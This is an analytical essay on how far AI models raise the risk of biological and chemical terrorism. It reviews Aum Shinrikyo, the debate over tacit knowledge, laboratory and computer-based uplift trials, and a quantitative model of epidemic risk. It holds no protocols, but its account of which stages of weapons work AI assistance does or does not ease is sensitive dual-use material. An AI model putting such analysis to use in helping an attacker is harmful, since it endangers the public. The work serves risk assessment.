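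The sect's organisation explains much of this failure. About a dozen leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from skills they could have found elsewhere. Asahara could start and fund a project at once, but the hierarchy gave decisions to people who were poorly placed to make them. For example, the virologist ran a programme that depended on growing bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara.

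The police were very slow to pursue Aum, but even the expectation of a raid disrupted its work. In 1990 the police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect expected a search to follow, so it dismantled its weapons facilities, and it did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

Bleek calls Aum's biological failure overdetermined. If the sect had solved the problem that stopped it, several others would probably have stopped it next. In the chain model, Aum faced more than one hard step, so help with any single step would have changed little. A capable AI system might have supplied some of the missing expertise without anyone else learning the secret. It would have helped less with subordinates who hid bad results.

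Danzig and colleagues nevertheless treat Aum's failures as a warning, because the sect kept trying after repeated accidents and eventually produced a weapon that killed. One former leader told them that the sect would have mass-produced chemical weapons if it had had a few more years. At the launch of the study's first edition, Danzig compared the threat from such cults to Russian roulette. Bleek expects that later groups may be less inept, but warns against generalising from one very strange case. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) describes how the sect became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for security services around the world. An unusual group that also looked for machines to cause earthquakes therefore heavily shapes what those services expect.

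### The argument over tacit knowledge

Bleek thinks that Aum's biologists lacked tacit knowledge in particular. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that no individual can hold all the tacit knowledge a weapons programme requires. Individuals hold some of it, and may not know they have it. A team creates more by working together, and loses it when the members separate. How an organisation arranges its work also affects whether people learn from one another.

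Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from state programmes. When a Soviet institute sent detailed written instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site then took three more years. A secret group has a harder task, because hiding from the police makes it difficult to organise people so that they can learn. It may also have to buy equipment from many suppliers, and the pieces may not work together.

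Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI removes few of these obstacles. A chatbot's step-by-step answer is still written information, and a beginner can't tell when it is wrong. An expert can spot errors but must still test the advice in a laboratory.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. A person can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but say that the simplest forms of misuse would not require it. To show that basic competence is common, they cite an estimated 131,500 American degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM competition each year.

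Jefferson and colleagues used the same competition to show how badly students struggle. Both accounts can be true because a student may quickly learn routine work and still fail to make a new biological system function. The two sides disagree about which of those abilities a dangerous project needs. Ouagrham-Gormley's examples are states that wanted a dependable weapon in quantity, which may be a harder goal than a lone attacker's. SecureBio's figures mostly describe people who learned openly, with teachers and proper laboratories, and a secret group would have neither.

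Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined individual can learn a difficult procedure, but it is weaker evidence about biology. After interviewing Aum's members, Danzig thought that a trained person could follow a recipe in chemistry, but that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

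The barrier may also be weakening. Revill and Jefferson found that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of one laboratory trial by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so a lack of practical skill was probably not the only thing that held the beginners back. If so, some of the protection that people credit to tacit knowledge came from the weakness of the models, and better models would remove it.

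### The insider

Whoever sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, avoided most of this difficulty. The letters went to American news organisations and two senators. The FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the army's biodefence laboratory for about two decades. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

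If the FBI was right about the 2001 anthrax letters, a single insider did more harm with biological weapons than Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and millions of dollars, and AI would have added little to the access and practice he already had.

Even then, the sender does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some of the letters included instructions to take penicillin, and the FBI suspected that Ivins wanted to revive interest in a vaccine programme he worked on. The best-known case of a capable biological attacker is therefore weak evidence for the apocalyptic residual and stronger evidence that screening and supervision matter in the few places where capable people work.

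### Whether AI can replace helpers

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks fear of the lone attacker is mostly fiction. In The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, he proposes that an individual's power to kill has not increased over time. He asked weapons experts how many people someone acting alone could kill, and they said several hundred, whether with old methods such as fire or new ones such as machine guns. Larger attacks involve more people. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or at most about three per employee.

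Kelly explains this by saying that killing on a larger scale takes more cooperation, and each extra person might refuse or resist. With invented numbers, if each helper has a 5 per cent chance of informing the police, a group with 20 helpers stays hidden 36 per cent of the time, and a group with five stays hidden 77 per cent of the time. An AI system that did the work of the other 15 would more than double the group's chance of staying hidden.

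Using a weapon can take far fewer people than building it, which the comparison with the Manhattan Project obscures. Developing the bomb took 130,000 people, but the aircraft that dropped it on Hiroshima carried a crew of 12. Someone who obtains a tool doesn't need its builders' consent to misuse it. This applies to AI, since thousands of people may work on a model that one person then uses.

Kelly accepts that AI might one day replace the hundreds of people a lone villain would need, but expects society to use the same systems to find and stop such projects. That would work only if defenders acted in time. AI can offer expertise and do computer work, but it cannot yet replace a trusted accomplice who handles materials or guards a building. A developer that can monitor how people use its model may provide some of the resistance Kelly expects from human helpers.

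Aum fits Kelly's argument poorly, because cooperation produced little resistance. One member testified that Asahara always assigned crimes to several people, who watched one another and hesitated to object. Leaders isolated or killed dissenters. A person working alone with an AI system has no accomplice to fear, but their resolve may weaken without a group to sustain it.

### Forecasts of attacks that have not happened

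In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 experts on weapons proliferation and security. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29 per cent. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) ranks the survey among the most notorious predictions of a period when several prominent people expected terrorists to cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years.

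No nuclear attack has taken place, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast. A 29 per cent risk of an attack leaves a 71 per cent chance of none. Even if the same yearly risk had continued until late 2026, the chance of no attack would have been about 49 per cent. A sceptic who put the ten-year risk at 1 per cent would have given a 98 per cent chance of no attack over the same period, which is only about twice as high.

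The survey's estimate of the chance of any attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons within ten years was higher, at up to 70 per cent. The closest match to that forecast may be the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, which killed hundreds of people, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state, not terrorists.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* instead extrapolates from past attacks, using the pattern that attacks ten times as deadly are about three times rarer. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.5, which is so small that the rarest, deadliest attacks account for most of the expected deaths. If the pattern held up to a limit of five billion deaths, about nine-tenths of the expected deaths would come from attacks that killed more than 50 million people. No terrorist attack has come close to that size, so nearly all of the estimate comes from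 events for which there are no data.

Small changes in the exponent greatly change the estimated risk. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes an attack that kills five billion people nine times rarer. Lowering it to 0.41, the paper's figure for wars, makes such an attack more than seven times as common. The calculation also assumes one attack a year, although only one of the 42 recorded bioterrorist incidents killed anyone. If the power law describes only deadly attacks, correcting for this would cut the estimated risk about fortyfold.

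The estimate could also be too low. Most past attacks harmed only the people directly exposed, so a curve fitted to them may not predict the harm from a contagious disease, which spreads from one victim to the next.

### Whether easier means create intent

All these estimates separate the wish to cause mass harm from the means. Bostrom suggests the two are connected, because the first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon would show everyone else that the option existed. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons may have begun in a similar way. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later its leader, wrote that the group had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. By contrast, according to Bleek, Aum's failures led Asahara to decide that the Americans had exaggerated the danger to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

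Aum's intent developed in stages. In 1988 its leaders covered up a follower's accidental death. The next year they killed a member who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who opposed them, along with his wife and baby son. By the spring of 1990 they were trying to poison large numbers of strangers. Few if any people would have belonged to the apocalyptic residual when they joined the yoga school. Wider events can also change intent. Olvera suggests that large economic shifts could leave more people angry enough to take an interest in biological weapons.

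Making an attack quicker to prepare may matter as much as making it cheaper, because people can lose the wish to kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the people still committed to an attack change their minds every three months. Only one in 256 would still be committed at the end of a two-year project, compared with one in two at the end of a three-month project. Cutting the project from two years to three months would multiply the number who stay committed to the end by 128, even if the same number of people began. It would make far less difference to someone like Breivik, who spent years preparing.

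## What trials in biology have measured

To measure uplift in biology, researchers compare people who have AI and the internet with similar people who have only the internet.

The first trials tested only written work. In a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, small teams planned an imaginary biological attack, some with a chatbot and some without. Judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI's trial that year, which supplied Walsh's data, was also inconclusive. Half its participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Both trials used chatbots from 2023, so they are poor evidence about current models.

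Such trials remained rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, although it left out OpenAI's trial from the year before. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. None of these trials tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the average person.

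A random draw put 77 people in the AI group and 76 in the internet group. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody could ask another person for help. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

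Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them formed a core sequence that resembles the work of making a virus from its genetic code, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers chose completion of all three as their main measure before the trial began. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

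| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. It also grew cells about six days sooner. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of the AI group grew cells, compared with 63 per cent of the other group, and that difference was significant. But researchers who make many comparisons can expect an occasional significant result by chance.

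Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. A 50 per cent increase is therefore quite plausible, and a fivefold one is very unlikely. They devised this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance. The same statistical model put the gain for the whole core sequence at 1.32, partly because AI gave no advantage in assembling DNA. The simplest chain model would give 2.9, because it compounds a gain of 1.42 over three tasks.

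Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do laboratory work teaches more than reading about it. Two-fifths of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped. On the cell-growing task, heavy users of AI did no better than light users.

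Participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, so their success rates are too high to apply to a novice working alone. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and ask others for advice. These differences affect both groups, and nobody knows whether they make the trial's estimate of uplift too high or too low.

### Why a trial can miss a real effect

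Four successes against five is very little evidence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. It depends on how many people take part and how many of them succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, or about 14 people against 31. A trial of that size would nearly always detect such a large difference. But the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. If AI had really raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. For a rise to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

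By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the smaller of those two increases. The Active Site trial had about 76 in each group and cost $1.9 million.

Chance makes the results of small trials much harder to interpret. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a harmless three-day task. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT had made no difference, luck alone would still have given its users at least that large a lead about one time in four.

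Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues thought their task was too easy to be a good test. A trial can't measure AI's effect well if nearly everyone can do the task without AI, which leaves little room for improvement, or if almost nobody can do it even with AI, which leaves too few successes to compare. The researchers concluded that small trials should record where and why people get stuck rather than aim for statistical significance. This is sensible for a group of ten, but a government or company that needs to know how big the effect is still needs a large trial.

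### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8 and 16 per cent. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent.

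The virologists' main error was to overestimate beginners. They expected nearly five times as many people to succeed without AI as actually did, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Their two forecasts imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by 1.33, close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters judged the difficulty of the tasks better but expected AI to double the rate.

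After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030. These increases are small given how quickly the technology is improving. The forecasters made these predictions before anyone had looked closely at why the AI group did so badly at assembling DNA.

### Wrong advice and newer models

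Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 began the DNA task and 12 completed it. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 had made the right choices before the practical work started, which suggested that most of them failed for lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that only 29 people had, in their last attempt, made choices that could have worked, and that the other 31 could not have succeeded however skilful they were.

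The models often gave wrong advice on those choices, even though the choices required only a computer and a language model would be expected to help most with such work. Among the 29 people whose choices could have worked, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people, or roughly a third of the AI group, would have completed the task. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who noticed bad advice may also have been better at the practical work.

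Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. In the chain model, doubling the success rate at this one task would roughly double the share of the AI group that completes the whole sequence, to about 10 per cent. The forecasters' 7 per cent may therefore be too low. A repeat trial of the same size would have less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting such an increase.

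This is a general problem because of the delay between running a trial and publishing it. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, according to Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The results appeared in February 2026, eight months after the trial started, and by December the models it began with were about a year and a half old. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between.

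METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a study outside biology, gives some idea of how much difference a new model can make. Participants had eight hours to make a computer program run faster and were randomly assigned either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. The Active Site trial would have missed a similar gain that occurred after the summer of 2025.

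Progress at a computer may carry over only partly to the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The criteria rewarded agreement with what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

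No one seems to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models yet. The 2025 result is good evidence about the models available that summer, but the advice that held participants back has since improved.

### Much larger gains on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where the whole task took place at a computer. The researchers, from SecureBio, the AI data company Scale AI and elsewhere, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the increase in the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one.

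Participants in both trials used some of the same models, so the models' age cannot explain why this gain is so much larger than the one in the laboratory. Quoting either result alone would be misleading, because those models helped much more with the planning and analysis of a physical project than with carrying it out.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups had attempted. On a test of practical virology, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. The experts had no AI and at most half an hour for each question, so these scores don't mean that the novices had a virologist's expertise.

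AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets, where the internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the problem, and they suspect that this removed the main benefit of AI, finding the right information. A mistake in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that set. If the researchers' explanation is correct, much of the uplift on the other sets came from AI finding information that novices struggle to find themselves.

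AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On one test set, a model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices using AI scored 25 per cent. The novices may have overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. As AI agents take over more of the computer work, a user's lack of skill will matter less for that work, but it will still matter at the laboratory bench.

### Trained biologists with AI

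Anthropic tested people with more training before it released Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with doctorates or similar training, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure that had already been published. Six used only the internet, ten also had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

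Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview plans were also significantly better than those of the internet group. Five plans that the model wrote on its own averaged 4.0. Every plan had critical errors, and the best had two. The groups were small, so the results are uncertain. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three.

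One critical error is enough to make a plan fail, so cutting the average number of critical errors by a third may not produce any working plans. It does leave fewer errors to find and fix. The danger of a nearly correct plan therefore depends on whether the person using it can recognise its remaining errors.

Later in 2026, Anthropic gave a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, to five three-person teams of non-experts, and again every plan had critical gaps. It also ran a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, worked out how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that AI made up for much of what the generalists didn't know. It doesn't show that the generalists were better, because this would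 happen by luck one time in five if all six teams were equally good.

The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. No team worked without AI, so this comparison rests on the graders' judgement. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably identify the specialists' submissions.

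Anthropic concluded that its own model, Mythos 5.1, cannot replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees. But it objects that the conclusion depends on the subjective judgements of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemistry, and that no independent group checked those judgements.

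### The argument that experts come first

Most of the largest trials used novices, because people who worry about a lone attacker usually imagine someone untrained. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to watch. Someone with partial training starts closer to the feasibility threshold, needs help with fewer steps, knows what to ask, and can often recognise a wrong answer. By the time a model can get a novice through a difficult project, it will therefore have been able to help trained people for some time, so a trial with novices will reveal the risk late.

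Much of the evidence fits the view that AI helps experts more than beginners. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others built those errors into their plans. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more out of the model. Reilly and colleagues found that, given a one-sentence hint, an AI agent often showed that it had the knowledge to choose the right experiment, and an expert is more likely than a beginner to supply that hint. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the chatbot raised experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

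Some of the experts who tested Mythos Preview had nearly the opposite impression, that the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned, however, that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI can help people from neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge, while it mostly helps specialists work faster and troubleshoot.

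The person who gains the most skill from AI is not always the one who becomes capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project requires a skill of 80 out of 100, and that AI raises a novice from 10 to 40, a biologist from a neighbouring field from 60 to 85, and a specialist from 90 to 95. The novice gains the most but still falls far short, and the specialist was already capable, so only the biologist from the neighbouring field becomes capable because of AI. In this example, the first people AI makes capable are those with partial training, and a trial that compared only novices and specialists would miss them.

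There are far more novices than experts, so most people who want to cause mass harm are probably untrained. That is a good reason to worry about what happens once novices become capable of it, but it doesn't change which group becomes capable first.

Anthropic's safety thresholds for novices and specialists cover different tasks, so they don't show that novices become capable first. As a precaution, the company treats its best models as able to give significant help with existing weapons to people with basic technical training. It has concluded that the models cannot replace top specialists in developing new weapons, which is much harder.

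No published laboratory trial seems to have tested whether AI helps experts. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's panels of specialists, who used its models to write plans they considered largely workable. The panels produced only written plans. They also had no comparison group of specialists working without AI, so nobody can tell how much the models contributed.

A proper trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. Experts are expensive to recruit and vary greatly in skill, so random assignment could easily put the better ones in the same group. One solution is to have each person do some tasks with AI and similar ones without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with ten of their novices, and compare the two sets of results for each person. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, and Active Site has proposed extending its method to doctoral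 students.

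## From trial results to an estimate of attacks

A trial can show that AI helps an extra ten people in a hundred finish a laboratory task. A government deciding whether to restrict an AI system also needs to know how many more attacks that could lead to. In a 2025 bioterrorism report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, Luca Righetti tried to estimate this for one kind of attack, in which lone attackers cause an epidemic. He counts groups of up to five people as lone attackers if no state or terrorist organisation directs them. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

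### The six numbers

Righetti's model multiplies six numbers. The product of the first three is the number of capable people. Multiplying that by the fourth, the intent rate, gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. Multiplying by the fifth gives the expected number of epidemics, and multiplying by the sixth gives the expected number of deaths.

| Number | Meaning | Main evidence | Top of range ÷ bottom |
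|---|---|---|---|
| People | How many have a given level of training and enough money | American degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world | 4 |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert estimates and forecasts | 40 |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | Past plots and crimes, forecasts | 7 |
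| Intent rate | Share who would make a serious attempt in a given year | Past plots, other rare kinds of violence, forecasts | 100 |
| Escalation | Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Private conversations with experts | 4 |
| Deaths | Average toll of such an epidemic | History of natural epidemics | 100 |

The last column compares the two ends of Righetti's 90 per cent ranges. Where the ranges differ by training, it uses the range for science graduates.

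Righetti divides people into three classes by training, because skill varies widely. About 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to try. Another 20 million have a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million have the money but neither qualification. To get the first two figures, he started with the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates and 435,000 bachelor's degrees that American universities award each year. He added up the graduates of working age, allowed for skills that fade or go out of date, and removed people who could not pay for a laboratory.

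Laboratory success was harder to estimate, partly because it depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at past terrorist plots and concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. At that rate, of those willing to put in a month, about 16 per cent would put in six months and 8 per cent a year. As a rough check, he compared this with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

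In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about many of the same numbers. The median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8 per cent chance of laboratory success after three months and a 7 per cent chance after a year. Most of the predicted successes therefore come from the few people who would persist for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate substantially, an AI system would have to speed up the many people who would otherwise quit within three to six months.

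Righetti settled on laboratory success rates of about 20 per cent for the biologists, 1 per cent for the science graduates and 0.05 per cent for everyone else. Survey respondents disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and experts he interviewed were just as divided. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

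Righetti estimated the chance of operational success by comparing attackers with people who had attempted other difficult crimes. Only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, but 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. He raised his estimates because anyone who has mastered the laboratory work is probably unusually able or determined. His tables give 65 per cent for biologists and 26 per cent for the other two classes. The text gives 50 per cent for novices, but 26 per cent comes much closer to reproducing his totals.

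### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

GovAI's main scenario assumes a hypothetical AI system with no safeguards. In the scenario, the system raises science graduates' laboratory success from about 1 per cent to about 11 per cent in a three-month randomised trial. It also helps them write plans that a panel of national-security judges rates as satisfactory. Based on the Active Site trial, the models of mid-2025 are unlikely to produce a laboratory gain that large.

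If an AI system passed both thresholds, Righetti estimates that the number of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, or from one every 670 years to roughly one a century. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that such a system would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

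The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to classes with a low intent rate. The figures in the table below are products of Righetti's central estimates for each class. The table's totals, 98,000 capable people now and 1.13 million with AI, differ a little from his because he ran simulations that drew each number from a range.

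| Class | Capable now | Capable with AI | Yearly intent rate per million, now and with AI | Share of risk now | Share of risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists | 19,500 | 39,000 | 0.3, unchanged | 76% | 21% |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 20% | 61% |
| Everyone else | 26,000 | 520,000 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 | 3% | 18% |

Biologists make up a fifth of the capable people today but account for three-quarters of the risk. Righetti gives them a higher intent rate because they are more likely to know that such an attack is possible and to expect it to work. AI doubles the number of capable biologists, but it increases the number of capable science graduates 11-fold and the number of capable people in the third class 20-fold. The average capable person therefore becomes less likely to attempt an attack.

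Even the sevenfold increase depends on an assumption about motives. Righetti doubles the intent rate of the two less trained classes, reasoning that more people will try something if they think it will work. Without that doubling, the risk would rise only about 4.4-fold. Three reviewers of his estimates considered a similar increase in intent and decided it was too speculative.

The same figures support the argument for watching experts first. Suppose AI doubled the biologists' laboratory success and helped nobody else. The number of capable people would rise by 20 per cent but the risk would rise by about 76 per cent, so counting newly capable people would understate the increase in risk.

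In another scenario, AI also makes the attacks more dangerous. The number of capable people stays at 981,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths reach 52,000. This is a performance effect, since the same people can do more harm.

### How uncertain the result is

Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent today, and from 0.15 to about 13 per cent with the hypothetical AI. For deaths, the ranges are 146 to 35,000 today and 1,200 to 305,000 with the AI. Much of the uncertainty is about inputs such as the intent rate, where an error would push both estimates in the same direction, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

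The headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are the medians of the simulations. The averages are higher because a few simulations, in which several inputs are high at once, produce very large death tolls. If the results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, Righetti's ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year now and 58,000 with AI. A government comparing the cost of safeguards with the lives they save would normally use the average, so the headline figures probably understate the case for safeguards.

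Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were slightly lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The six experts alone expected a smaller change. They thought the number of capable people would rise from 75,000 to 350,000 and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent.

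The reviewers read a draft of GovAI's report before they answered, which weakens the support their agreement provides. The larger survey is a better check, since its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. Its closest comparable answers implied a rise from 0.3 to about 2 per cent, also roughly sevenfold, though they may include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents.

The reviewers' individual answers varied so widely that some of their 90 per cent ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew at each stage of the calculation, with typical ranges spanning a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that this is a general limit of such models, because nobody can be very confident in the final figure without being very confident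 in every number used to calculate it.

Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage can also make the estimate too low, for the same reasons as in the chain model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points to alternative routes past a stage, and Righetti warned his reviewers to allow for correlated abilities.

### The number that matters most

The intent rate is the hardest of the six to estimate. The range for deaths is equally wide, but it can draw on centuries of data on natural epidemics, whereas no lone attacker is known to have caused an epidemic. Righetti therefore inferred the intent rate from other rare kinds of violence and from past plots that might have led to epidemics if the attackers had been able to cause them. The past plots suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, a third of the rate he chose.

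Righetti makes an arithmetic error in one of his comparisons. In the main text, he divides the 32 plots against American presidents by 400 million person-years, which gives about 0.1 per million people a year. But about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years amount to 14 billion person-years, so the true rate is about one in 400 million a year, the figure in his appendix. That is more than 30 times lower, and it supports a lower intent rate than the 0.03 per million he assigns to science graduates.

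However, public records leave out plots that the police stopped quietly or the plotters abandoned. For one toxin, some experts told Righetti that the true number of American cases each year was more than 30 times the public figure. The survey's median intent rate for highly trained people was also about 30 times Righetti's. If that were right, capable biologists alone would carry out a successful attack about once every five years. That is hard to believe because no such attack is known, and Righetti treated the survey's answers as an upper limit.

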